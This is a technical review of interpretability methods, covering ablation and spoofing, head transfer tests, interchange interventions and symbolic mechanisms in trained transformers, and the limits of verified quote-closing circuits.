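| What Somani removed | What kept running | Right out of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 7.11 | the circuit with both program heads | 640 |
| Any one connection | the final three-connection circuit | 640 |
| Heads 7.11 and 9.0 | the full model | 1,256 |
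| The whole circuit selected before calibration | the full model | 710 |

The 710 correct answers are only 70 more than a network that always printed the same mark would get. The network must therefore answer at least 546 prompts (1,256 − 710) correctly without the two heads but incorrectly without the circuit's other components. The native route may use some of those components. MLP 0 is an obvious candidate, since its output is available to every later layer. Or the route may use none of them and fail because losing so many components disrupts the layers it runs through.

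Somani also reports having accidentally ablated the selected circuit earlier, before installing any programs. After this ablation, the full model made the right decision on 93.75% of prompts, and the circuit alone on 75%. Somani doesn't give the number of prompts, and these figures don't measure the same thing as the 710. Part of the circuit was probably still working, because removing all of it would have left nothing to carry the type of mark, and the circuit alone would have scored 50% on a balanced set.

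The accidental ablation raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 24.67 to 25.46. Somani takes the worse quote closing and nearly unchanged perplexity together as evidence that the circuit contains computation relevant to the task. That seems right, but perplexity is a weak test of whether the damage was limited to quotes. Average loss per token rose by about 0.03, which could come from a rise of 3 on one token in a hundred. Many narrow abilities could fail without raising the average much more.

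### What a total loss can mean

When replacing a component makes a network fail completely, the component may have been computing the answer or carrying the information that determines it. It may instead have enabled another component to do so. Or the network may not have needed the component, and the replacement value may have caused the failure by pushing later layers outside their normal range.

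Three toy networks show how similar these cases can look. Let $s$ be +1 for a double opening mark and −1 for a single one, and let $a$ be the head's output. Each network produces a double mark when its margin is positive.

| Role of the head | Normal output | Margin | Accuracy after zero ablation | Accuracy after mean ablation | Accuracy with output from an opposite-mark prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
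| Carries the type | $a=s$ | $a-0.5$ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Enables another component | $a=1$ | $as-0.5$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Disrupts later layers when missing | $a=5$ | $s-\max(0,\,2-a)$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Zero ablation can't distinguish the three cases. Mean ablation and an opposite-mark donor both identify the head that carries the type, but neither separates enabling from disruption. Gradually reducing the head's output does separate them. At 60% of normal output, the margin in the enabling case falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on a double-quoted prompt. The margin in the disruption case stays at 1, because an output of 3 is still high enough for the later layers to work normally.

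Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the damage done by the replacement value. A spoofed network may treat the prompt as a different prompt or enter a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. Neither that constant nor zero carries information about the particular prompt, so any additional damage from zero ablation must come from the choice of zero.

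That further damage can be large. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, replacing the median component's output with the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling. At least on this task, most of a typical component's measured importance under zero ablation therefore comes from spoofing.

Spoofing can't explain the 640 in Somani's final circuit, because replacing the head's output with any constant leaves accuracy at 50%. But it could explain part of the fall to 710 in the full model, where Somani set many components to zero at once.

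### Transistors that only one game needs

An experiment on a computer chip shows how easily a researcher can mistake an enabling part for a specialised one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Engineers already understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's conclusions against how the chip actually works.

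Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether it could still draw the first frame of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 others it stopped only one. Those 186 transistors implement simple functions, such as adding bits, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading", since it could suggest that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. The results probably differ between games because their start-up code uses different functions of the chip.

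The paper describes the disabled transistors as removed, but the simulation forced each one to stay switched on. A transistor stuck on sends a false signal to the rest of the chip, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Some of the failures may therefore come from this signal rather than from the missing function.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would mean more if the chip performed the same operation at every step. Quote closing is closer to that than a video game is, but if researchers measure only quote closing, a head that handles just one step of the task can still look like a quote-closing head.

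### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Researchers usually support a claim about a head's role with further tests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asks whether heads that pass three common tests can also carry a computation into another prompt. The study covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times, with 25 items per task.

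To test necessity, Quirke zeroed heads and looked for sets of up to five that damaged one task more than the others. This produced a clearly selective set for 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, including factual recall as a control. To test decodability, Quirke used a simple classifier to identify the task from the selected heads' outputs, with 76% to 93% accuracy. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the selected heads are distinctive.

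The restoration test removed a head, then restored its original output at only some positions. In the transfer test, Quirke moved a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that required a different computation, such as subtracting times instead of adding them. If the head carries the requested operation, the network's output should shift towards the source operation's answer.

In Qwen, the leading head of the five selected for clock times was moving general information about the source prompt, not the instruction to add. The case was promising because removing all five heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely, while the worst effect on another task was a factor of 1.6. Restoring the leading head's output across the prompt also repaired 82% of the damage that removing it had done. But moving that output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised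 the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation.

Other heads were similar or had almost no effect:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by restoring it on the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
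| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 |

In the Mistral comparison task, the transfer raised the source answer's margin over the correct one by 0.236, but a control that kept the same relation raised it by 0.279. None of the eight heads or sets of heads that Quirke highlights as repairable on the prompt passed the transfer test.

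A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head carries no computation, because the method may miss it. Quirke checked this with a direction in Qwen's residual stream already known to represent a task. Adding it to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, but when the prompt asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, against 33% for the strongest random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a network suitable for this test.

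Quirke doesn't claim that the operation is missing from the models. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, and other components could carry the operation. There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a head can be necessary, contain readable information about the task and repair the damage from its own removal without carrying a computation that works in another prompt.

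### Checks that narrow the explanations

If removing a head damages only one task, the head is less likely to be a general-purpose component, but the choice of comparison tasks matters. In Qwen, removing head 23.12 lowered the log-probability of correct answers more on arithmetic than on other tasks. When Quirke counted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell 9.2% on arithmetic and 10.0% on the worst-hit control, which was mostly clock times. For head 7.11, bracket closing would be a demanding comparison because it also requires finding an opening symbol and copying its type. If removing the head damaged both tasks equally, calling it a quote-closing head would be too specific.

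Restoring a head's output at only some positions shows where that output matters, whereas restoring all of it recreates the original run. In Qwen, restoring head 23.12 only while the model produced the answer repaired all of the damage, compared with 2% when it was restored only on the prompt. Quirke concludes that the head supports the answer rather than selecting the operation. For quote closing, a researcher could restore head 7.11 only at the last position, where the network predicts the closing mark. Full recovery would mean that the head's output at earlier positions doesn't matter.

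Transfer is also uninformative in the three-connection circuit. The logits there depend only on the head's output, so replacing that output with the one from an opposite-mark prompt must give the opposite answer. The test could fail only in the full model.

Even a successful transfer can mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that common interventions create internal states that natural inputs don't produce. Suppose two activations always form a point within a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The new state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a path the network never normally uses, and that path may produce the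 answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such paths into four language models, including GPT-2 Small. The added paths were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then trained an intervention to change "he" to "she" or the reverse. When individual neurons in the added paths had abnormal activity, those paths supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. That is reassuring, though the test often misses paths in which every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement depended on abnormal activity in one deliberately difficult setting,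 where the intervention had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Swapping a head's whole output between matched prompts is safer than searching for an intervention that works, because the head does at least produce that output itself.

Another check is to install a wrong program in a program head on purpose. In `x = 'a' + "b`, the correct program reads from the double mark before `b`. A wrong program could read from the first quotation mark in the text, which is single. If the program's choice of token determines the answer, the network should now print a single mark. If later layers only need some normal-looking signal from the head, the network should still print a double mark, because the head is still copying from a real quotation mark. A fall in accuracy alone would prove little, since Hayes and colleagues' wrong programs did more damage than deleting the heads.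 A single mark would be better evidence because it is the specific error the wrong program predicts. This check also tests the readable part of the head separately, because it changes only the program, whereas removing, restoring or transferring a head's output tests the whole head, including its learned value and output maps.

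## Do trained networks contain symbolic operations nobody installed?

Researchers can also look for a program in an unmodified network. They work out which variables a program for the task would need, swap the network's internal values between two inputs, and check whether the network's answer changes as the program's would.

### Abstract patterns in Llama3-70B

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, continues patterns of arbitrary words. Each prompt contains two complete examples and an unfinished third. If the examples are "fox cup fox" and "pen hat pen" (pattern ABA), "sun key" should continue with "sun". If they are "fox cup cup" and "pen hat hat" (ABB), it should continue with "key". The model was right 95% of the time. Because the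 words are random, the model can't get the answer from associations between particular words.

Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head perform the task. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They mainly copy that word's position, so the third word gets a label meaning "same as the first" (A) or "same as the second" (B). In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to these labels and predict the next label. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that label in the unfinished example and copy it.

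To find the heads, they moved head outputs from donor prompts into other prompts, a method known as causal mediation analysis. They chose the prompts so that a label and a word would have different effects. This is a shortened version:

| Prompt | Example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fox cup fox | sun key | sun |
| Donor | cup fox fox | key sun | sun |

If a head carries the answer word, moving its output between the prompts doesn't change the answer, because both prompts have the same one. If it carries the label B, the original prompt's answer should shift to "key", which is wrong for both prompts. The test for retrieval heads kept the pattern the same and swapped only the two words in the unfinished example.

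Each head's score is the change in the difference between two logits, the predicted new answer's minus the original answer's. If the difference rises from −4 to −1, the head scores 3, although the model still gives the original answer. The scores therefore rank heads by influence but don't show that any one head controls the answer. The high-scoring heads appeared in the expected order of layers, and their attention patterns largely matched the proposal.

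Yang and colleagues then removed the heads of each type cumulatively, starting with the highest scores. For all three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In the control, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers first, and had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

This is good evidence that the model needs these heads, but the control is weak because it removes the heads least likely to matter. A stronger control would use heads whose removal disturbs the model equally, as Gong and colleagues did for backup heads. The fall to zero is also larger than losing the label alone would suggest. A model that couldn't distinguish A from B might still split its probability between "sun" and "key", giving the right word about a half. Either the later heads can't retrieve any word without a label, or the removals also cause more general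 damage.

Yang and colleagues also call the heads sufficient, because moving their outputs changes the answer predictably. This is weaker evidence of sufficiency than testing the circuit alone would give.

### What "symbolic" means here

In this work, a symbol is an internal value that represents a role and stays the same whichever word fills the role. Later components use it to fetch the word, much as a computer uses a pointer to fetch a value from memory. The heads still compute their attention patterns from queries and keys, and nobody has replaced them with code.

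The labels aren't perfectly abstract either. Yang and colleagues compared head outputs across prompts and found that the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were mostly similar when the roles matched, but retained some information about the particular words. A program variable set to A would hold no information about the word "fox". Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements an approximate version of the three steps.

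In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small on a simpler version of the task, with one complete example. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, later layers rotated the representations of the two candidate words, depending on the pattern, so that the correct word reached the output.

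The test for a role variable was to subtract the average activation for one role, add the average for the other, and count how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. With a vocabulary of 500 or more words, this flip rate was close to 100%. With 100 words it was 5%, although the network still generalised to new prompts. In another experiment, every word appeared in only one role during training. The networks were nearly perfect on similar prompts, but their flip rate was close to zero. These networks could get the answer by learning which words belonged to which role.

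Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has a role variable. A plain multilayer perceptron with no attention also had a flip rate of 100%, but Li and Webb say that how it implements the symbolic mechanism is still an open question. So a high flip rate doesn't show how a network uses a role variable.

### Swapping one variable

Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions to train networks to follow known programs. The same intervention can test a network trained only on the task. Researchers run the network on a base input and replace an internal value with the one it computes on a source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer.

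The difficulty is knowing what to replace, since a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for a direction or a small set of directions in the activations instead. If the columns of $R$ are these directions, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, the new activation is

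$$\tilde h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

Suppose $h_b = (3, 1)$, $h_s = (1, 5)$ and there is one direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The base activation $h_b$ has a component of 2.6 along this direction, and the source activation $h_s$ has a component of 4.6. The swap adds the difference of 2 to $h_b$ along the direction, giving $(4.2, 2.6)$. The component of $h_b$ at right angles to the direction stays the same.

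DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn the directions that maximise agreement with the program. Because it searches for an intervention that works, it carries the risk that Liu and Chen demonstrated with their added paths. Fresh test pairs and control programs help to show whether the match is more than a product of the search.

### Adding one in binary

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, used DAS on a transformer trained to add one to a binary number. They took their program from B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. With the input bits $b_1 \dots b_n$ written from most to least significant, the program computes three values for each position $k$:

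```
bit(k)    = b_k
carry(k)  = 1 if every bit to the right of k is 1, otherwise 0
output(k) = 1 if exactly one of bit(k) and carry(k) is 1, otherwise 0
```

The last position has no bits to its right, so its carry is always 1. This is the one being added. For 1011, or eleven, the program gives 1100, or twelve:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
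| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher replaces the carry at position 2 with 0, the output there should change from 1 to 0, making the whole answer 1000. The new carry can come from either 1110 or 1010, since both have a carry of 0 at position 2. Using both sources shows whether the swap really moves the carry:

| What the swap actually moves | Output at position 2, source 1110 | Output at position 2, source 1010 |
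|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 | 0 |
| Input bit | 0 | 1 |
| Finished output digit | 1 | 0 |

Only a direction that holds the carry gives the predicted 0 in both cases. A direction that holds either of the other values passes about half of such tests, which is chance level.

The network has two layers with two heads each, and about 404,000 parameters. It scored perfectly on held-out tests at all five lengths, from 8 to 24 bits. For 16-bit numbers, the average scores over five training runs were 0.98 for the input bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output. Each variable scored best where Lu and colleagues expected it: the input bit after the first attention layer, the carry after the first MLP layer, and the output after the second. After the first attention layer, the carry and output scored near chance, at 0.53 and 0.52.

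An untrained network scored 0.50 to 0.51 on all three variables. When Lu and colleagues tested the adding program on a network trained to subtract one, the input bit still scored 0.97, as expected, because both tasks need it. The carry and output scored only 0.54 and 0.52.

Another control, in which Lu and colleagues replaced the program's output rule with AND or OR, is harder to interpret. The output score fell to 0.52 with AND and 0.54 with OR, but the bit and carry scores didn't change. They take this to confirm that each variable is tested independently. But their score compares the network's answer with the whole program's answer, which depends on the output rule. At position 3 of 1011, replacing the carry with 0 should give an output of 1 under the correct rule and 0 under AND, so a network that follows the correct rule should fail this test of the AND program. The unchanged scores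 suggest that Lu and colleagues didn't apply the altered rule when scoring the bit and carry, so the subtraction network is the better control for the carry.

The results also leave open how the network computes the carry. It could use the input bits to the right, which attention must first bring in because an MLP layer works on one position at a time. It could also use the output digits it has already been given. Once an output digit differs from the input, every later output digit must be 0, as in 1011 → 1100. The test checks only the carry's value, which is the same under both methods. Whether a different program could align equally well is a separate question.

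The scores do show a change that training accuracy doesn't. In the 16-bit experiments, the network had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800, but all three scores stayed near chance until about step 12,500. They rose above 0.95 by about step 18,600, when the network also began to solve new examples. A simple classifier could read each variable from the trained network with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping values along the classifier's direction produced results that matched the program only 68% to 82% of the time, so a variable can be readable from a direction that the network doesn't fully rely on.

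### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 37.8-million-parameter transformer to find the value of a variable. This is a short version of the task:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8. The real programs have 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the chain to the answer is one to four steps long. After training on 450,000 programs, the network answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

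The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 steps, it learned only to answer with a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. It then learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains often start there. Much later, it learned to follow chains, and accuracy rose to 99%.

Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, then copied the network's internal values for the changed program into its run on the original to trace the number. In programs where the early-line shortcuts fail, the number mostly moved along the chain from one assignment to the next, through attention heads in layers 6 to 9. One head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately. This account is incomplete, because in four-step chains the signal disappeared after the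 second assignment.

When the answer was on the first line, the network's earliest layers often moved it straight to the end of the prompt. This shortcut from the second phase was still present at the end of training. A program that follows every chain would therefore match almost all of the network's answers but misdescribe how the network gets many of them. The shortcut is active in normal operation, unlike a dormant backup.

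Wu and colleagues also swapped the parts of the activations that represent numbers and variable names. The answer changed as predicted for 92.17% of number swaps and 87.08% of name swaps. These results are evidence that the network represents names and values separately, as a program would, but the match is looser than in the binary network.

### Applying an unfamiliar function

In *Circuit explained* (2026), Tang, Lake and Jazayeri studied a small transformer that learns new functions from its prompt. If B means blue and D means pink, the example `B S D = pink blue pink` shows that S outputs the colors of the third, first and third symbols, in that order. If A means red, `A S B` should therefore give "blue red blue". The network has two encoder layers, which read the prompt, and two decoder layers, which write the answer. After training on 10,000 such problems, it solved 94% of 2,000 new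 ones.

Tang and colleagues traced the computation through a chain of attention heads. Some heads label the colours in the example with the positions of the symbols they came from. Others label the colours available for the answer with the positions of their symbols in the question. An output head then matches the two sets of labels and copies the right colour. The circuit rearranges positions without storing a separate meaning for each function, and classifiers trained to identify the function from the network's activations did no better than chance.

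To test whether the network uses a position-matching procedure, Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of the two symbols in the question. The output head's attention moved to the other colour as predicted, while randomly shuffling the labels did not move it systematically. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%. If the network relied on these labels alone, the swap should have made most answers to two-symbol questions wrong. Tang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to redundant heads, and removing any single head did little damage. The procedure therefore describes one way the network reaches its answers, but not everything it does.

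The procedure is also narrower than a general rule for applying functions. Writing `S A B` instead of `A S B` reduced performance to chance, because the circuit depends on the function symbol, `S`, being second. Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second network, which has three encoder and three decoder layers and solved 96.0% of its test problems.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

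In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found something much less like a single algorithm. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and operator to the last position, where MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are needed to preserve most of the performance.

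Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, digit patterns or the size of one input. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

Partial rules can still combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158, the correct answer, fits the third. No single neuron carries out the subtraction, and the model could fail on another problem where the active rules don't separate the right answer from nearby numbers.

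The study found a matching pattern for 91% of the most important neurons. It counted a match when more than 60% of the prompts that most activated a neuron fitted the pattern, so these descriptions are approximate. They also cover only problems the models answered correctly. A bag of heuristics could still be written as a symbolic program, but it is evidence against the idea that the models follow a general procedure such as column subtraction.

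*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extended this account by finding that three Llama-3 models each use a core set of these neurons across equations, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run corrected most failures, including more than 97% for addition and subtraction. But both runs had the same correct answer, and the model had already begun to represent that answer in these layers. The copied activations may have carried the answer itself, so the result doesn't show that the heuristics computed it.

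Naganna and colleagues also describe competing explanations. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues proposed that separate paths handle a number's approximate size and its finer details, while Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models use geometric representations of numbers. Cheng and colleagues found that models first represent the operation in a word problem abstractly and then compute the result. These accounts may describe different parts of the same computation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

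### How close the networks come to exact operations

| Study | Model and training | Task accuracy | Main departure from an exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 0.4 million parameters, one task | 100% | 2% to 4% of variable swaps disagree with the program |
| Wu and colleagues | 38 million parameters, one task | over 99.9% | Shortcuts handle some inputs |
| Tang and colleagues | Four layers, one task | 94% | Redundant heads, and failure when the function symbol moves |
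| Yang and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, general text | 95% | Role labels retain traces of particular words |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Four models of up to 70 billion parameters, general text | Only correct answers studied | Many partial rules instead of one algorithm |

The binary network provides the best evidence for nearly exact symbolic operations. It was also trained under the most favourable conditions. Its task consisted of true-or-false steps, it had no other task to learn, and its training used strong weight decay, a penalty that favours smaller weights. Without weight decay, the lowest of its three scores was only 0.53. Lu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether larger networks that learn many tasks also represent each variable along a single direction.

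Small networks matched symbolic programs more closely than large ones did, but size may not be the reason, because the large models also differed in task and training. The task clearly matters, because in the same model, Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues found approximate variables for word patterns, while Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of partial rules for arithmetic.

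## Does a program that matches a circuit explain all of it?

Even a perfect match between a program and a circuit covers only the inputs tested. Somani ran into this problem while searching the GPT-2-scale model for sparse circuits that follow the reference rule exactly, before building the three-connection quote circuit.

### Testing circuits on fresh prompts

The first search seemed to succeed, but its 128 test prompts turned out to be 16 templates, each repeated eight times. Somani then ran three more rounds under a stricter procedure, each time selecting a circuit on one set of prompts and testing it once on a new set. Later rounds could use those test prompts for selection but not for testing.

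| Round | Prompts for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit right | Bracket circuit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 3 | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the first round, the bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to select it but wrong on nine of the new ones. For the third round, Somani changed the selection rule to prioritise a large margin on a circuit's worst prompt over a small number of connections. The bracket circuit now passed, but it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads. It seems to leave out connections but no components, because its 158 nodes match the total of the model's heads, 12 MLP layers, embedding and output. The quote circuit had only 17 connections and got one double-quoted prompt wrong.

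The two tasks use different symbols but follow the same rule, which is to find the opening symbol and choose the closing symbol of the same kind. Somani concludes that the circuits differ in size because of how the model spreads the two behaviours over its components, not because of the algorithm's difficulty. Someone who knew only the program could not predict whether the circuit had 17 connections or 340.

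The contrast is less sharp than it looks from those two numbers, because the smaller bracket circuit from the second round missed only one prompt, and so did the 17-connection quote circuit in the third round. Many of the extra bracket connections may serve only to get the last fraction of a percent right.

A circuit can also get every prompt in a sample right and still fail on others. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 has about a 61% chance of getting all 256 prompts in a random sample right. Even a score of 512 out of 512 only rules out failure rates above about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

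### What the proofs cover

Somani responded by giving up any claim about new prompts. The declared domain is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, made up of the 768 selection prompts and 512 fresh prompts from the last round.

For the constructed quote circuit, Somani proved three properties on this list besides the necessity of each connection. Equivalence means that, on every prompt, the circuit gives the closing mark selected by the reference rule a higher logit than the other closing mark. A comma or another word could still have a higher logit than either mark.

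A circuit is invariant if it gives the same answer to prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the words inside the quotation. Here invariance follows from equivalence, because if the circuit always agrees with the rule, and the rule doesn't depend on those words, then the circuit's choice can't depend on them either. Invariance would be more useful for a circuit with no reference rule to compare it with.

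The proof handles one prompt at a time. The tokens determine where the program reads. Each neuron in MLP 0 applies one of two linear formulas, depending on whether its input is positive or negative, and the verifier determines the sign using exact fractions. The rest is linear, so the circuit reduces to two exact logits, which the verifier compares. The full set of checks took 66.61 seconds. An earlier method encoded the whole circuit for a solver, and building the encoding took about 494 seconds for a single prompt, or more than seven days for the list.

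Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to compare the answers. But running it can't establish robustness, because robustness has to hold under infinitely many small disturbances.

### The robustness radius

The disturbances apply to $r$, the circuit's final vector at the last position, just before the output map turns it into logits. The logit for a mark $t$ is $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers. If the circuit chooses mark $y$ over mark $z$, its margin is

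$$m = (u_y - u_z)\cdot r + b_y - b_z$$

Now add a disturbance $\eta$ to $r$, with no entry larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction. The margin changes by $(u_y-u_z)\cdot\eta$. The worst disturbance moves every entry by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{z,i}|$. The answer therefore survives every disturbance with $\epsilon$ below

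$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{z,i}|}$$

Suppose the vector has three entries, $u_y-u_z$ is $(3,-2,0)$ and the margin is 0.1. The absolute values of the entries of $u_y-u_z$ add up to 5, so the radius $\rho$ is 0.1/5 = 0.02. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the worst disturbance subtracts 0.01 from the vector's first entry and adds 0.01 to its second. This lowers the margin by 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, which is half of it. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the worst disturbance reduces the margin to zero.

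In the real circuit, the radius ranged from 0.0151 to 0.0364 across the 1,280 prompts, so every prompt passed at the level of 0.01 that Somani had set. Values near the output of the full model had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the guaranteed disturbance of 0.01 is about 3% of normal variation.

The guarantee covers a change earlier in the circuit only if that change alters each entry of the final vector by at most 0.01. The rest of the full model also writes to this vector, probably with much larger values, so the guarantee for the circuit alone doesn't apply to the full model.

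### Two counterexamples

The quote circuit is known to fail outside its domain. A solver found a counterexample among synthetic inputs of at most three tokens, and Somani kept it in the published record to show the limits of the claim.

In another counterexample, a program describes a circuit only from the outside. Somani started from circuits based on Gao and colleagues' sparse network, trained a small network to copy each circuit's answers, and searched for a program that matched the copy. The programs could use counters, toggles and small state machines, among other parts. Somani then used a solver to search a bounded set of inputs for any on which the program and the copy disagreed.

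For brackets, the solver proved that no such input exists. For quotes, the program had matched all the examples, but the solver returned the three-token input `! " !`, for which the program output a double closing mark while both the circuit and its copy output a single one.

The program's answer was correct under the ordinary rule for closing quotations, because the only quotation mark in the input is double. But the program was supposed to describe the circuit, which gets this input wrong. Testing the program only against the rule would not have revealed the mismatch. Somani notes that the counterexample rules out the family of programs in the search, not every possible program, and suggests using such failures to identify the condition a program is missing.

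### The part without a program

Even within the 1,280 prompts, the program covers only the first line of the quote rule. MLP 0 and the head's value and output maps carry out the rest of the rule by encoding the kind of mark, copying it and using it to raise the logit of one closing mark. In a model of this size, MLP 0 alone has about 4.7 million weights.

The circuit's connections make this numerical part simpler than its size suggests. MLP 0 receives only the embedding, so its output at each position depends only on the token there and the position number. If the program puts all its weight on an opening mark $q$ at position $j$, the margin for a double mark is

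$$m = g(q,j) + c, \qquad g(q,j) = u\cdot W_O W_V M(e_q + p_j)$$

Here $e_q$ and $p_j$ are the embeddings of the token and the position. As before, $M$ is MLP 0, $u$ is the conversion to a logit difference and $c$ is the fixed biases. Somani doesn't take this step, but it would let a small table replace the millions of weights on this domain. The table would need one number for each opening token at each position where it occurs. If the program spread its weight over several tokens, the margin would use a weighted average of these numbers. If it puts all its weight on one token, the equivalence proof amounts to checking that $g + c$ is positive for every double mark in the list and negative for every single one.

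Such a table would fully describe what the numerical part does in this circuit. But it would not explain how the neurons in MLP 0 produce the numbers, so nobody could use it to predict the answer for an opening mark at an unlisted position. It would also fail in the full model, where MLP 0 receives the output of the 12 heads in its layer as well, so its response to the opening mark can depend on the text before the mark.

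The task may not need MLP 0. The two kinds of quotation mark have different embeddings, so a retrained head could probably read the kind directly from the embedding. The resulting circuit would have two connections instead of three and could pass the same equivalence test.

The readable part can also differ from the heads it replaces without changing the answers. In Somani's small network, the accepted programs matched every answer on the domain, but their attention patterns had an intersection over union of only 0.69 to 0.88 with those of the heads they replaced.

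### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could list every possible circuit in it and run each one alone.

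Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for every labeling of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as true, and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both labels fit every activation, but they describe the circuit differently.

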